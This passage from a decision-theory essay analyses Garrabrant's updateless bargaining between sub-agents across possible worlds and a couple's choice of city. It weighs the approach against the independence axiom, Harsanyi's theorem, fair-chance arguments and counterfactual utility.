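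Oddly, the rule can also imply that dividing your time between two desires is no better than choosing one at random and spending all your time on it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the rule to a philanthropist who is unsure whether to support poverty relief or animal welfare. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, the rule rates dividing the budget and tossing a weighted coin to decide where all of it goes equally. They doubt that people who want to divide a budget would be just as happy with the coin. Similarly, someone who likes to play for an hour every evening might not accept a one-in-three chance of playing all night.

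### One gamer across five worlds

Garrabrant's model has five types of world, numbered 1 to 5. An hour spent on saving the world does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. We can call this number a world's leverage. The person chooses a share of time to spend on saving in each world, from p₁ to p₅. The total amount of saving is

S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

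and the total amount of gaming is G = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅).

Suppose first that the gamer wants as much gaming as possible across all five worlds, wherever it happens. The gamer is then a single party with a third of the power, and the Nash rule maximises S²G. An hour of saving does the most good in world 5, so the person should fill that world with saving first, then world 4, and so on.

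| Worlds devoted entirely to saving | Saving (S) | Gaming (G) | S²G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 2 | 288 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 14 | 1 | 196 |
| All five | 15 | 0 | 0 |

No agreement that divides the time within a world raises the product above 288. A little more saving in world i raises the product only if 2i/S > 1/G, or equivalently i > S/(2G). With S = 12 and G = 2, this threshold is 3. More saving would help only in worlds 4 and 5, where all the time already goes to saving, and less saving would help only in worlds 1 and 2, where none does. The shares of time spent on saving in worlds 1 to 5 are therefore 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

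If the person had spent two thirds of their time in every world on saving, S would have been 10 and G would have been 5/3. The new plan raises these to 12 and 2, so both sub-agents do better, as the rescuer promised.

### Five gamers with one world each

But the gamer in world 5 never gets to play. If its preference is local, the constant gaming of its versions in worlds 1 and 2 does nothing to satisfy it. Garrabrant imagines asking his own gamer, before he has found out which world he is in, whether it would prefer more gaming concentrated in a few futures or less gaming spread equally across all of them. It chooses the equal spread. He concludes that the gamer is a coalition of versions, one in each world, and that treating them as a single party was a mistake.

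He therefore replaces the gamer with five local gamers, each with 1/15 of the power. Let g₁ be the share of time spent on gaming in world 1, and so on. The rescuer keeps 10/15 of the power because it cares about every world equally. Raising the Nash product to the fifteenth power gives

S¹⁰ × g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × g₅

Garrabrant finds the maximum by using the fact that the geometric mean of a set of positive numbers is never higher than their ordinary average, and equals it only when all the numbers are the same. He multiplies g₁ by 10, g₂ by 20, and so on up to 50 for g₅. This multiplies the whole product by a constant, so it doesn't affect which agreement is best. The product now contains fifteen numbers, ten of which are S. Their sum is

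10S + 10(g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ + 4g₄ + 5g₅)

All the time in each world goes to either saving or gaming, so S and the bracketed amount always add up to 15. The fifteen numbers therefore always sum to 150 and average 10. Their product is highest when they all equal 10, which means that S is 10 and the gaming shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The saving shares are then 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

An hour of gaming in world 5 prevents five times as much saving as an hour in world 1. Under this agreement, the rescuer gives up one unit of saving for each gamer, so the gamer in world 1 can play all the time, but the gamer in world 5 can play only a fifth of the time.

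Garrabrant doesn't give a general rule, but the same reasoning leads to one. Suppose there are n equally likely worlds, the gamers have a combined power of w, and world i has leverage Lᵢ. At the best agreement, a small change in gᵢ must not raise the product, which requires

(w/n) ÷ gᵢ = (1 − w)Lᵢ ÷ S

So Lᵢgᵢ, the saving given up for the gamer in world i, is the same in every world. Adding these amounts together shows that the gamers cost the rescuer a fraction w of all the saving that was possible. Each gamer gets an equal part of this, so

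gaming time in world i = w × mean leverage ÷ leverage in world i

In Garrabrant's example, w is 1/3 and the mean leverage is 3, so the gaming time is 1/i. If the formula gives more than 1 for some world, the gamer there plays all the time and the other gamers can play somewhat more than it gives them. If the worlds aren't equally likely, we can weight both the mean leverage and the gamers' power by probability.

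Splitting the gamer into five changes the result only because the five want different things. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that dividing a party into copies with the same preferences doesn't change the result of the Nash rule, because xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ. Five gamers who all wanted the highest total amount of gaming would have the same effect as one, and the shares would go back to 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. For the same reason, the result is the same whether we count one rescuer or a separate rescuer in each world.

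The gamer's choice of an equal spread doesn't clearly show that its preference is local. Suppose a gamer cares only about its own world and enjoys every hour as much as the last. Before it knows which world it is in, it should want the highest average amount of gaming, even if all the gaming happens in one or two worlds. If it prefers an equal spread, either the first hours of gaming are worth more to it than later ones, or it cares how gaming is distributed among its versions, which is a nonlocal preference. We would get the same Nash product as above from a single gamer with a third of the power whose utility was the geometric mean of the five gaming shares. The calculation therefore works equally well for five gamers who ignore each other and for one gamer who wants its versions treated fairly.

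### Do the gamers in high-leverage worlds lose out?

Garrabrant says that his agreement doesn't exploit any of the preferences. The rescuer in world 1 is happy to do no saving there because the person does more of it in other worlds. Every gamer gets some time to play, whereas a gamer who never played would be a sign of exploitation. The gamer in world 5 comes closest to being exploited, with only a fifth of the time. Garrabrant says this is less than a third because the person's versions in other worlds also have preferences about what happens in world 5.

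To test the claim, suppose that the gamer and the rescuer in each world bargain without considering the other worlds. The bargain in world i then maximises (i × p)²(1 − p). The world's leverage, i, only multiplies this by a constant, so the person spends two thirds of the time on saving in every world. Total saving is two thirds of 15, or 10, the same as under the joint agreement.

| World | Gaming share, separate bargains | Gaming share, joint bargain | Change in saving under the joint bargain |
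|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | +1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/5 | +2/3 |

The extra saving in worlds 4 and 5 only makes up for the saving lost in worlds 1 and 2, so the rescuer is no better off. The gamers in worlds 4 and 5 have given up some of their time so that the gamers in worlds 1 and 2 can play more, but they don't care about those other gamers and get nothing in return. This looks a lot like exploitation, although the other gamers benefit from it rather than the rescuer.

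A gamer who doesn't yet know which of the five worlds it is in would prefer the joint agreement to separate bargains, unless it is very cautious and looks mainly at the worst possible outcome. The average gaming share is about 0.46 under the joint agreement and 0.33 under separate bargains. The joint agreement is better even by the geometric mean, which penalises unequal shares, at 0.38 to 0.33. But this doesn't show that the agreement is good for a gamer who knows it is in world 5.

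The sacrifice can also be much larger. Imagine a thousand equally likely worlds, of which 999 have leverage 1 and the last has leverage 10,000. In the joint bargain, the gamers in all the ordinary worlds play all the time. The rescuer has 2/3 of the power and the gamer in the last world has 1/3,000, so the rescuer has 2,000 times as much power. That gamer gets to play for 1/2,001 of the time, or about 43 seconds a day. This is not much better than never playing, so the joint bargain also looks exploitative if never playing is a sign of exploitation.

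### What happens if there is no agreement?

The joint agreement and the separate bargains give different results because they have different disagreement points. Garrabrant's model measures gains in the joint bargain from zero, as though nobody would play at all unless all the parties agreed. Measured from zero, the gamer in world 5 gains a fifth of the time. But if each world would otherwise make its own bargain, this gamer already has a third of the time and would refuse less.

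With five local gamers, no joint agreement can improve on the separate bargains for everyone. More gaming in one world means less saving there, and the person would have to make up for it with more saving in another world, which would leave the gamer there worse off. So if the disagreement point is two thirds saving in every world, the joint bargain leaves that split unchanged.

With a single gamer who cares about the total, the parties can still improve on the separate bargains. They start with 10 units of saving and 5/3 units of gaming, and the Nash rule still takes them to 12 and 2. So if the gaming preference is nonlocal, the rescuer can still concentrate on high-leverage worlds after the disagreement point changes, whereas Garrabrant's compromise for local gamers no longer holds after that change.

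When two people are in a dispute, there is usually a fact about what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, discussing moral uncertainty, treat a person's moral theories as the bargaining parties and give each theory power according to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. They note that this bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. The same is true of sub-agents in one person's head, especially if some of them are in other worlds.

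Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points. One gives every party the worst result it could get from any available option, which in the five-world model is the same as Garrabrant's zero. Another is a lottery in which each party's chance of choosing for everyone equals its power. In a single world, this would lead to saving two thirds of the time on average. The lottery doesn't work for local gamers in a joint bargain, because a gamer who won would have no preference about what happens in the other four worlds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the lottery is not well defined when a party is indifferent between several favourite options.

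Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a disagreement point based on property rights. They treat each moral theory as owning a share of the person's resources equal to the person's confidence in it, which it can spend as it likes. Theories make deals only if both sides benefit. Suppose a woman is unsure whether to give her money to deworming programmes or to local soup kitchens. The theories favouring each option have nothing to offer each other, so she should divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory.

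If we apply Kaczmarek and colleagues' approach to time, the gamer in each world owns a third of the evening. Local gamers have no reason to trade any of it away, so the person spends two thirds of the evening on saving in every world. A single gamer who cared about all five worlds would trade, and the saving shares would be 0, 0, 5/6, 1 and 1. These differ slightly from Garrabrant's result because Kaczmarek and colleagues use each party's power to decide what it owns, and then give the parties equal weight in the bargaining.

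Garrabrant's own story seems to support this disagreement point. The person has already been dividing their time two to one when the rescuer proposes to take leverage into account. If the gamer says no, the natural thing is to carry on as before. It is hard to see why the gamer should lose time it already has for refusing a new proposal.

### When the other rescuers are absent

Garrabrant calls his joint agreement "the most updateless version" because it allows as much trade between worlds as possible. He finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less than the agreement prescribes, but accepts that there could be one for playing more, since the versions of the person in other worlds who care about this world are not here to enforce their preferences.

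A change to the model shows what the first argument might involve. In the joint bargain, the gamer in world 5 faces the combined power of the rescuers in all five worlds, which is ten times its own. Suppose it bargains only with the rescuer in its own world, who has twice its power. This rescuer still cares about every world, so it counts the saving that happens elsewhere as part of its total. World i then maximises S²gᵢ, treating the amount of saving in the other worlds as fixed. The best gaming share is

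gᵢ = S/2i

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Suppose worlds 3, 4 and 5 do some saving and the other two do none. The three worlds could produce 12 units of saving if nobody there played, and each gives up S/2 units for gaming. So S = 12 − 3S/2, which gives S = 4.8. The gaming shares in these worlds are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.48. The formula gives more than 1 for worlds 1 and 2, so the gamers there play all the time.

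| Who bargains, and what happens without an agreement | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gamer for all worlds, with gains measured from zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Five local gamers in a joint bargain, with gains measured from zero | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 10 |
| Each world separately, where other worlds would carry on as they are | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10 |
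| Each world separately, with the rescuer's gain measured from no saving anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 4.8 |

The entries for each world show the share of time spent on saving. In the last row, each rescuer readily gives up saving time because the other worlds have already brought its total well above zero. Since all the rescuers do this, total saving falls to less than half of what it was under the joint agreement.

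However, this argument for playing more has a flaw. The rescuer in world 5 counts the saving in other worlds as part of what it gains from its bargain, although that saving would happen even if the bargain failed. If we include that saving in the disagreement point, we subtract it when we calculate the rescuer's gain. Only the saving in world 5 is left, and the share of time spent on saving goes back to two thirds. Caring about other worlds then makes no difference to the bargain, just as it makes no difference to an ordinary choice that affects only one world.

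Separate bargaining also supports playing less in some worlds. In world 1, the joint agreement lets the gamer play all the time because the rescuer expects extra saving in worlds 4 and 5. If the gamers in those worlds keep their third of the time, the extra saving won't happen, and the rescuer in world 1 has no reason to give up its two thirds. So Garrabrant's doubt about playing less seems justified for someone with unusually high leverage, but not for someone with unusually low leverage.

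### One large bargain or several small ones

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a similar problem in a case with only one world. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die. She also has $1 million to give either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a form of utilitarianism, under which how she spends the money matters much more, and in a theory closer to common sense, under which the killing matters much more. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value according to utilitarianism, and the second is its value according to the common-sense theory.

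| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash rule requires Jenny to toss a fair coin for each. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 according to both theories. If the theories bargain over the two choices together, each can concede the choice where it has less at stake. Jenny then lets two die and gives her money to reduce extinction risk, an outcome both theories value at 9.

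Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate choices small worlds and the combined choice a grander world. The grandest world would cover every decision Jenny will ever face, but nobody could work it out. Any smaller world seems arbitrary, and the Nash rule can give different advice depending on which one she uses. In 2019 they considered this a significant reason to prefer maximising expected value across moral theories. In the version they later published, they leave open which approach is better.

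Garrabrant's joint agreement is like Jenny's combined choice, except that both decisions matter under both of Jenny's theories, so a theory overruled in one decision can prevail in the other. The gamer in world 5 cares about only one world, and if it gives way there, nothing in the other worlds can compensate it. The usual reason for preferring the larger bargain, that everyone can gain from it, therefore doesn't apply to local gamers.

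The larger bargain also requires more information, because to use Garrabrant's rule, people need to know how much good they could have done in worlds they will never see. They don't need to know this if they bargain separately in each world. For example, if the five worlds had leverage 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 instead of 1 to 5, a person in the world with leverage 5 would play for two fifths of the time instead of one fifth, even though their own world was the same.

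Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to decide how large a bargain should be, because a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both her actions together, so she should treat them as one choice, but she can't decide on a plan for the rest of her life.

Under this rule, how someone in the five-world model divides their time depends on whether they plan before or after learning which world they are in. Beforehand, they can choose a plan for all five worlds, but once they know they are in world 5, they can choose only what to do there. If gains are measured from zero in both cases, someone who plans in advance will spend a fifth of their time in world 5 on gaming, while someone with the same desires who first considers the question after arriving there will spend a third. An updateless agent always follows the plan it would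 have made in advance, so it spends a fifth of its time there on gaming in either case.

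## Is it rational to let fairness here depend on what happens in other worlds?

In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, face much the same problem as a gamer and a rescuer who share an evening. They are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob might get a job in California, where he could try to save the world. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80 percent chance of an offer, and they will find out next week.

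Alice and Bob will move to California if Bob gets the job offer, and otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta. Bob does so well in the worlds where he gets the job that it seems fair for Alice to have her way in the others. So what they do in a world without the job depends on what happens in the worlds with it.

### The independence axiom

Garrabrant doesn't give the couple utilities, but these fit his story:

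| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the couple chooses the option with the highest product of their expected utilities, as in Nash bargaining between equals. If California isn't possible, Atlanta scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 and Boston scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so they choose Boston. With an 80 percent chance of California, they compare two plans.

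| Where they go if there is no offer | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.426 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |

The choice changes because the product depends on proportional gains. With only two cities, Boston is five times as good as Atlanta for Bob, while Atlanta is only two and a half times as good as Boston for Alice. Once Bob is likely to get California, a Boston fallback raises his expected utility by only about 10 percent, while an Atlanta fallback raises Alice's by 30 percent. With these numbers, the couple switches to Atlanta when the chance of California is above about 19 percent.

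This violates the independence axiom, the principle at stake in Gustafsson's money pump. If the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, adding the same chance of California to both shouldn't reverse that preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies independence and three other axioms must choose as though it were maximising expected utility. A couple that added up weighted utilities would satisfy independence, because California would contribute the same amount to both plans. The difference between the plans would be a fifth of the difference between Boston and Atlanta.

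The product rule also conflicts with the axiom in a simpler way. If only the two cities are available, a lottery with a 29 percent chance of Atlanta and a 71 percent chance of Boston scores about 0.22, more than either city alone. An expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to every one of its prizes. Garrabrant accepts both consequences and rejects the axiom.

### Can someone make the couple pay for nothing?

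The standard objection is that such a couple would waste money. Someone lets them choose between the two plans, and they pick Atlanta as the fallback. The job then falls through, and the same person offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay. They end up in Boston a penny poorer, though they could have chosen it as the fallback for free.

A couple that foresees this would have a bigger problem, because they would give up some expected utility in advance for a contract that bound them to Atlanta. Suppose the contract reduces each person's expected utility by a fraction x. It is worth signing if (1 − x)² × 0.426 is more than 0.360, so each of them would give up as much as 8 percent of their expected utility to stop themselves from changing their minds.

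Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't take the offer of Boston, because they are happy to move to Atlanta. Bob's preferences are "being extra satisfied" in the worlds where he lives in California, so he can accept a worse outcome in this one. The couple is updateless, so they still follow the plan that looked best before the bad news. Garrabrant thinks they might do this even if they had never compared Atlanta with Boston until the job offer disappeared. They could work out what they would have agreed to and do that.

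Refusing the offer protects the couple from exploitation. But if Bob's own preferences are local, the happy life he might have had in California does nothing for him in Atlanta. He had a good reason to accept the plan when he still had an 80 percent chance of the job, but that reason is gone. One commenter on Garrabrant's post argued that Bob would still be happier in Boston, and that his agreement with Alice matters only because breaking it would upset her. On this view, the couple is choosing between Atlanta and "Boston with an upset Alice", and we can describe that choice without mentioning other worlds.

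Garrabrant answered that he was describing the preferences of the couple, not those of either partner. The commenter's explanation seems better for a couple who made an actual agreement, but it doesn't cover the version in which they never discussed a fallback. In that version, Alice can't accuse Bob of breaking a promise, only of refusing to honour one they would have made.

### Could Bob compensate Alice?

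The same commenter argued that Alice and Bob would both do better with a kind of insurance, in which they move to Boston if the job falls through and Bob more than makes up for Alice's loss. Whether this works depends on what they can trade. If they can transfer utility one for one, perhaps by sharing money differently, Atlanta is worth 1.1 in total and Boston 0.9, so they should move to Atlanta and Alice should compensate Bob. If they divide the total equally, each gets 0.55 and the product is about 0.30, compared with 0.20 for Boston without compensation. At a different rate of exchange, Boston could be worth more in total. In either case, a chance of California doesn't change which city is worth more, so the couple no longer violates the independence axiom.

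Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the total and then compensate whoever loses. He assumes that Alice and Bob can't do this efficiently, and says this is why he made their decision a big one. The assumption is reasonable for a choice about where to spend the rest of one's life, but it narrows the argument. Most couples can at least partly compensate each other, for example by letting the partner who loses out choose the house or by visiting that partner's family more often.

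### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) contains one of the best-known arguments for adding utilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the couple all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the couple is indifferent between two prospects whenever both partners are. Then the couple's utility must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's. Roughly, the couple's utility can depend only on theirs, and all three utilities must average in the same way when prospects are mixed, which rules out a product. If Bob's utility counts twice as much as Alice's, for instance, the couple chooses Boston by 1.4 to 1.2 without California and by 2.20 to 2.16 with it.

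The theorem can't prove that Alice and Bob are making a mistake, because it assumes that the couple satisfies independence. It does show what they have to give up to use a different rule.

The economist Peter Diamond (1967) objected to that assumption. In a version of his example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Carl, with equal need and equal claims to it. If giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Carl, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to either of them outright. But many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. The product rule also ranks the coin toss higher. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient and not getting it is worth 0, giving it to either patient outright scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin scores ½ × ½ = 0.25.

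Harsanyi's defenders can appeal to an argument the economist Paul Samuelson made in 1952. A coin can't land both heads and tails, so what would happen after tails shouldn't "contaminate" a choice about what happens after heads. The philosopher John Broome similarly asks how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

However, Diamond's example doesn't force us to multiply. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023), compare several theories that might support using lotteries, and find that the best of them gives chances a value of their own. Suppose a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, not 0.5. A coin toss is then worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to Ann, so a hospital that adds up the value to each patient will toss the coin. The hospital avoids Harsanyi's conclusion because the patients don't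 value their prospects by expected utility.

### Does a couple have preferences?

Another commenter accepted that a group might have good practical reasons to use a rule like Garrabrant's, but denied that the rule describes a preference. Economists would normally call it a social choice function, a procedure for turning several people's preferences into one decision. Such a procedure can be useful without having the properties we expect of one rational person's preferences. The commenter worried that calling it a kind of rationality would make people think they had found an alternative to expected utility.

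Garrabrant asked a similar critic whether he thought Bob could have preferences but the couple couldn't, and if so, why. Garrabrant used a couple because it makes the desire for fairness easier to understand, but he thinks individuals can sensibly treat their own different kinds of preferences in the same way.

If "preference" just means something that satisfies the independence axiom, the objection is circular. But the case for fairness is weaker for one person than for a couple. Bob can reasonably complain if he and Alice always do what she wants. It is less clear that a person owes anything to their own desire to play video games. If they rarely play, they have less fun, and an ordinary utility function can already count that loss.

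### From what point should the couple plan?

Maximising the product of two expected utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so the couple's rule is a form of prioritarianism. Prioritarians think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. They apply a function to each person's well-being that gives less weight to each further gain, then add up the results.

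There are two ways to apply prioritarianism when the outcome is uncertain. Ex-post prioritarianism applies the function to how well off people are in each possible outcome, then averages the results. Ex-ante prioritarianism applies it to each person's *expected* well-being. If the function is a logarithm, the ex-post version always ranks Boston above Atlanta, because the worlds with California add the same amount to both plans. But it can also rule out a gamble that raises everyone's expected well-being. If Alice is the only person affected, it ranks a sure 1 above an even chance of 1.6 or 0.6, although the gamble gives her 1.1 on average.

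The ex-ante version accepts that gamble, but Gustafsson shows that it has a similar problem when people choose in stages. Suppose a fair coin has landed, and the couple can either take 1 each or divide things unequally. After heads, an unequal division gives Alice 1.6 and Bob 0.6, and after tails it gives Bob 1.6 and Alice 0.6. If they consider only what can still happen, equal shares score 1 and unequal shares score 0.96, so they always choose equal shares. Before the toss, each therefore expects 1, but each would have expected 1.1 if they had always chosen unequal shares. Using the rule afresh after each result violates what Gustafsson calls the Weak Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto Principle, which rules out a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expectation. He proves that the same problem arises for any function that gives less weight to further gains.

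An updateless couple avoids the problem by making a plan before the toss and carrying it out. At that point, always dividing things unequally scores 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so they plan to do that. *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) also connects concern for fair procedures with plans that people later want to abandon, and discusses sticking to the plan.

But this means that after heads, the couple knowingly gives Alice 1.6 and Bob 0.6 when they could have had 1 each. Gustafsson objects that this abandons the concern for the worse off that made prioritarianism attractive. He sees no reason why their earlier expectations should still matter once they know how the coin landed.

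He also thinks that any starting point would be arbitrary. Starting from each person's first choice won't work, because Alice might make the choice after heads and Bob after tails. If neither has faced a choice before, each will start from what they know now and pick equal shares. Starting from the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but many people might never have existed, so it is doubtful that they had any expected well-being then.

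The point from which Alice and Bob plan matters even for their choice of city. Suppose they plan as if from a time when each was equally likely to end up with either set of tastes, and the two rows of utilities use the same units. Each then expects ½(1 + 0.1) = 0.55 from Atlanta and ½(0.4 + 0.5) = 0.45 from Boston. They would choose Atlanta whether or not California was possible, and so would no longer violate independence. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to support adding utilities. Garrabrant's couple behaves as he describes only if they plan from a point after they know their own tastes but before they hear about the job. He doesn't explain why that is the right point, although it is the natural one for a couple who actually make their plan that week.

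### Writing the lost chance into the outcome

One reader thought the couple only seemed to violate independence because Garrabrant had described the outcomes too briefly. If the couple cares whether Bob got an offer, then "Atlanta, with no offer" and plain "Atlanta" are different outcomes and can have different utilities. The reader found this more natural than a preference that changes with the agent's beliefs, and said it removed all the appeal of Garrabrant's alternative to expected utility.

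Decision theorists disagree about whether such descriptions are legitimate. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Localism in decision theory* defines a localist as someone who thinks an outcome should include only certain features, such as how much money the agent has or how happy she is, and not how the outcome came about or what else might have happened. Schwarz rejects this restriction and thinks critics of decision theory have almost always been attacking the localist version. For example, people often demand more to give up a concert ticket than they would have paid for it. This looks irrational if only their final money and tickets count, but it makes sense if they also care about having lost something.

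The philosopher Lara Buchak defends localism by arguing that without it, decision theory rules out too little. Whatever someone did, we could describe the outcomes in a way that made it rational. We also couldn't work out what people believe and want from what they choose.

Schwarz replies that people can still use the theory to work out what to do given their beliefs and desires, and that it still requires their preferences to fit together. Their behaviour alone can't show that they are irrational, but he doesn't think it should. He also doesn't know anyone who seriously believes that choices alone determine what a person believes and wants. If we want to limit which desires are rational, he thinks localism sets the wrong limit. It allows a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217, but forbids a basic desire for fairness.

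Schwarz is persuasive about what people may care about, and Buchak's worry has an answer in this case because we can test the couple's description of the outcomes. If they really prefer "Atlanta, after Bob missed out on California" to "Boston, after Bob missed out on California", they will turn down the chance to switch to Boston for a penny. If they pay to switch, they were only using the fuller description as an excuse.

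The reader's proposal is too simple, though. If Bob's chance of an offer had been 10 percent instead of 80 percent, Boston would score 0.22 as the fallback and Atlanta about 0.18, so the couple would choose Boston. Bob gets no offer in either case, so a utility function that records only the city and whether he got an offer can't rank Atlanta higher in one case and Boston higher in the other. The description of the outcome also has to include how likely California was.

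### Which axiom rules out caring about what might have been?

*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) separates two ideas that seem to be one in Samuelson and Broome's argument. The first, ethical actualism, is the view that only what actually happens matters. The second, separability, requires that the value of what happens after heads doesn't depend on what would have happened after tails. The agent who wants a rescue in each of two worlds rejects only actualism, while the woman who enjoys her prize less when her counterpart loses rejects both. Alice and Bob's case is like hers, because the value of moving to Boston depends on how likely Bob was to get California.

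Describing outcomes more fully can satisfy ethical actualism, because anything that matters about what might have been becomes part of what actually happened. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this isn't enough to restore expected utility theory as they formulate it, because separability also limits an agent's beliefs. It requires that learning what would happen under one condition give her no information about what would happen under another. Suppose she knows that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize. If she learns that she would win by opening the left box, she can infer that she would lose by opening the right one. This inference is reasonable, but their version of the theory rules it out.

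Bradley and Stefánsson therefore extend the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's more permissive theory, in which the value of a prospect is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. They allow these ways to include facts about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Ann's getting the kidney is worth 1 if Carl would have got it had the coin landed differently, and 0.9 if she would have got it either way. The same values apply with their roles reversed. Tossing the coin is then worth 1, and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 0.9. Diamond's preference is consistent with taking averages, provided that what might have been can affect the value of what happens. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, calls a view of this kind modal consequentialism.

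*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) identifies an axiom that rules out a related kind of concern. In its example, a doctor must choose between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. An ordinary utility function depends on which treatment the patient received and whether the patient survived. A counterfactual utility function also depends on whether the patient would have survived with the other treatment. A doctor who wants above all to do no harm could use it to count a death that the drug caused as worse than a death that the drug would have prevented.

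Koch and colleagues prove that a preference over these fuller outcomes satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, including independence, if and only if it maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility function. To get back to ordinary utility, they must add a fifth axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. Suppose two prospects involve the same act and the same kind of patient, and each possible result of that act has the same probability in both. This axiom requires the doctor to be indifferent between them, whatever would have happened under the other treatment. Someone who cares about what might have been can reject it and keep the other four.

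The same method can explain choices like those Gustafsson's money pump exploits. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Koch and colleagues show that a person could choose this way by maximising a single utility function that includes regret, as long as the pain of missing out by some amount is greater than the pleasure of coming out ahead by the same amount.

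A preference can satisfy the axioms without being sensible. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone playing Russian roulette must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. Suppose an option has value only if the person survives and would have died under the other option, and that this value is halved for the safer option. If the two results are independent, the riskier option scores 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42, and the safer one scores half of 1/6 × 6/7, or 3/42, so the rule absurdly recommends the riskier option.

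But the same numbers could apply to a judge deciding whether to require cash bail, where the safer option slightly reduces the chance that a defendant is arrested again. The judge might reasonably give less credit for preventing an arrest if doing so means restricting someone's freedom.

These results don't apply directly to Alice and Bob. The doctor's counterfactuals concern what would have happened if she had chosen differently, while California depends on something the couple doesn't control. We could apply the same axioms to outcomes that include other results of chance. But the product rule also depends on how likely those results were, so the outcomes would have to include their probabilities too.

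A counterfactual utility function can be purely additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for what would happen under each act. When there are only two acts, some ordinary utility function leads to the same choices. With three or more acts, there may be no such ordinary function.

### Keeping to the result of a coin toss

A defender of fair chances still has to explain why anyone should respect a coin toss after the coin has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), consider someone who can either give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to whoever wins. She tosses the coin because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once it lands, exactly one person will get the good whatever she does, and she could avoid the loss by giving it to the person who wasn't in the draw.

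Bradley and Stefánsson argue that she should keep to the result. By tossing the coin she gave two people a chance, which was good for both of them, including the one who lost. If she ignores the result, she takes that benefit away. The same reasoning explains why she shouldn't toss again when she doesn't like the first result. If she tosses again only after heads, the person who wins on tails has a three-in-four chance overall and the other has one in four.

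They describe this in two ways. She may be choosing partly because of the past, which violates the rule that only what can still happen should matter. Or the outcome may include the chances she gave people, in which case she formally obeys the rule.

Fairness is a better defence of Alice and Bob than the happiness of a Bob who lives in California. When they agreed on Atlanta as the fallback, Alice gained a one-in-five chance of living there. If they now move to Boston, she never really had that chance, and the plan gave Bob what he wanted either way. Having had a fair chance is arguably a fact about this world, so Alice could care about it even if all her preferences were local.

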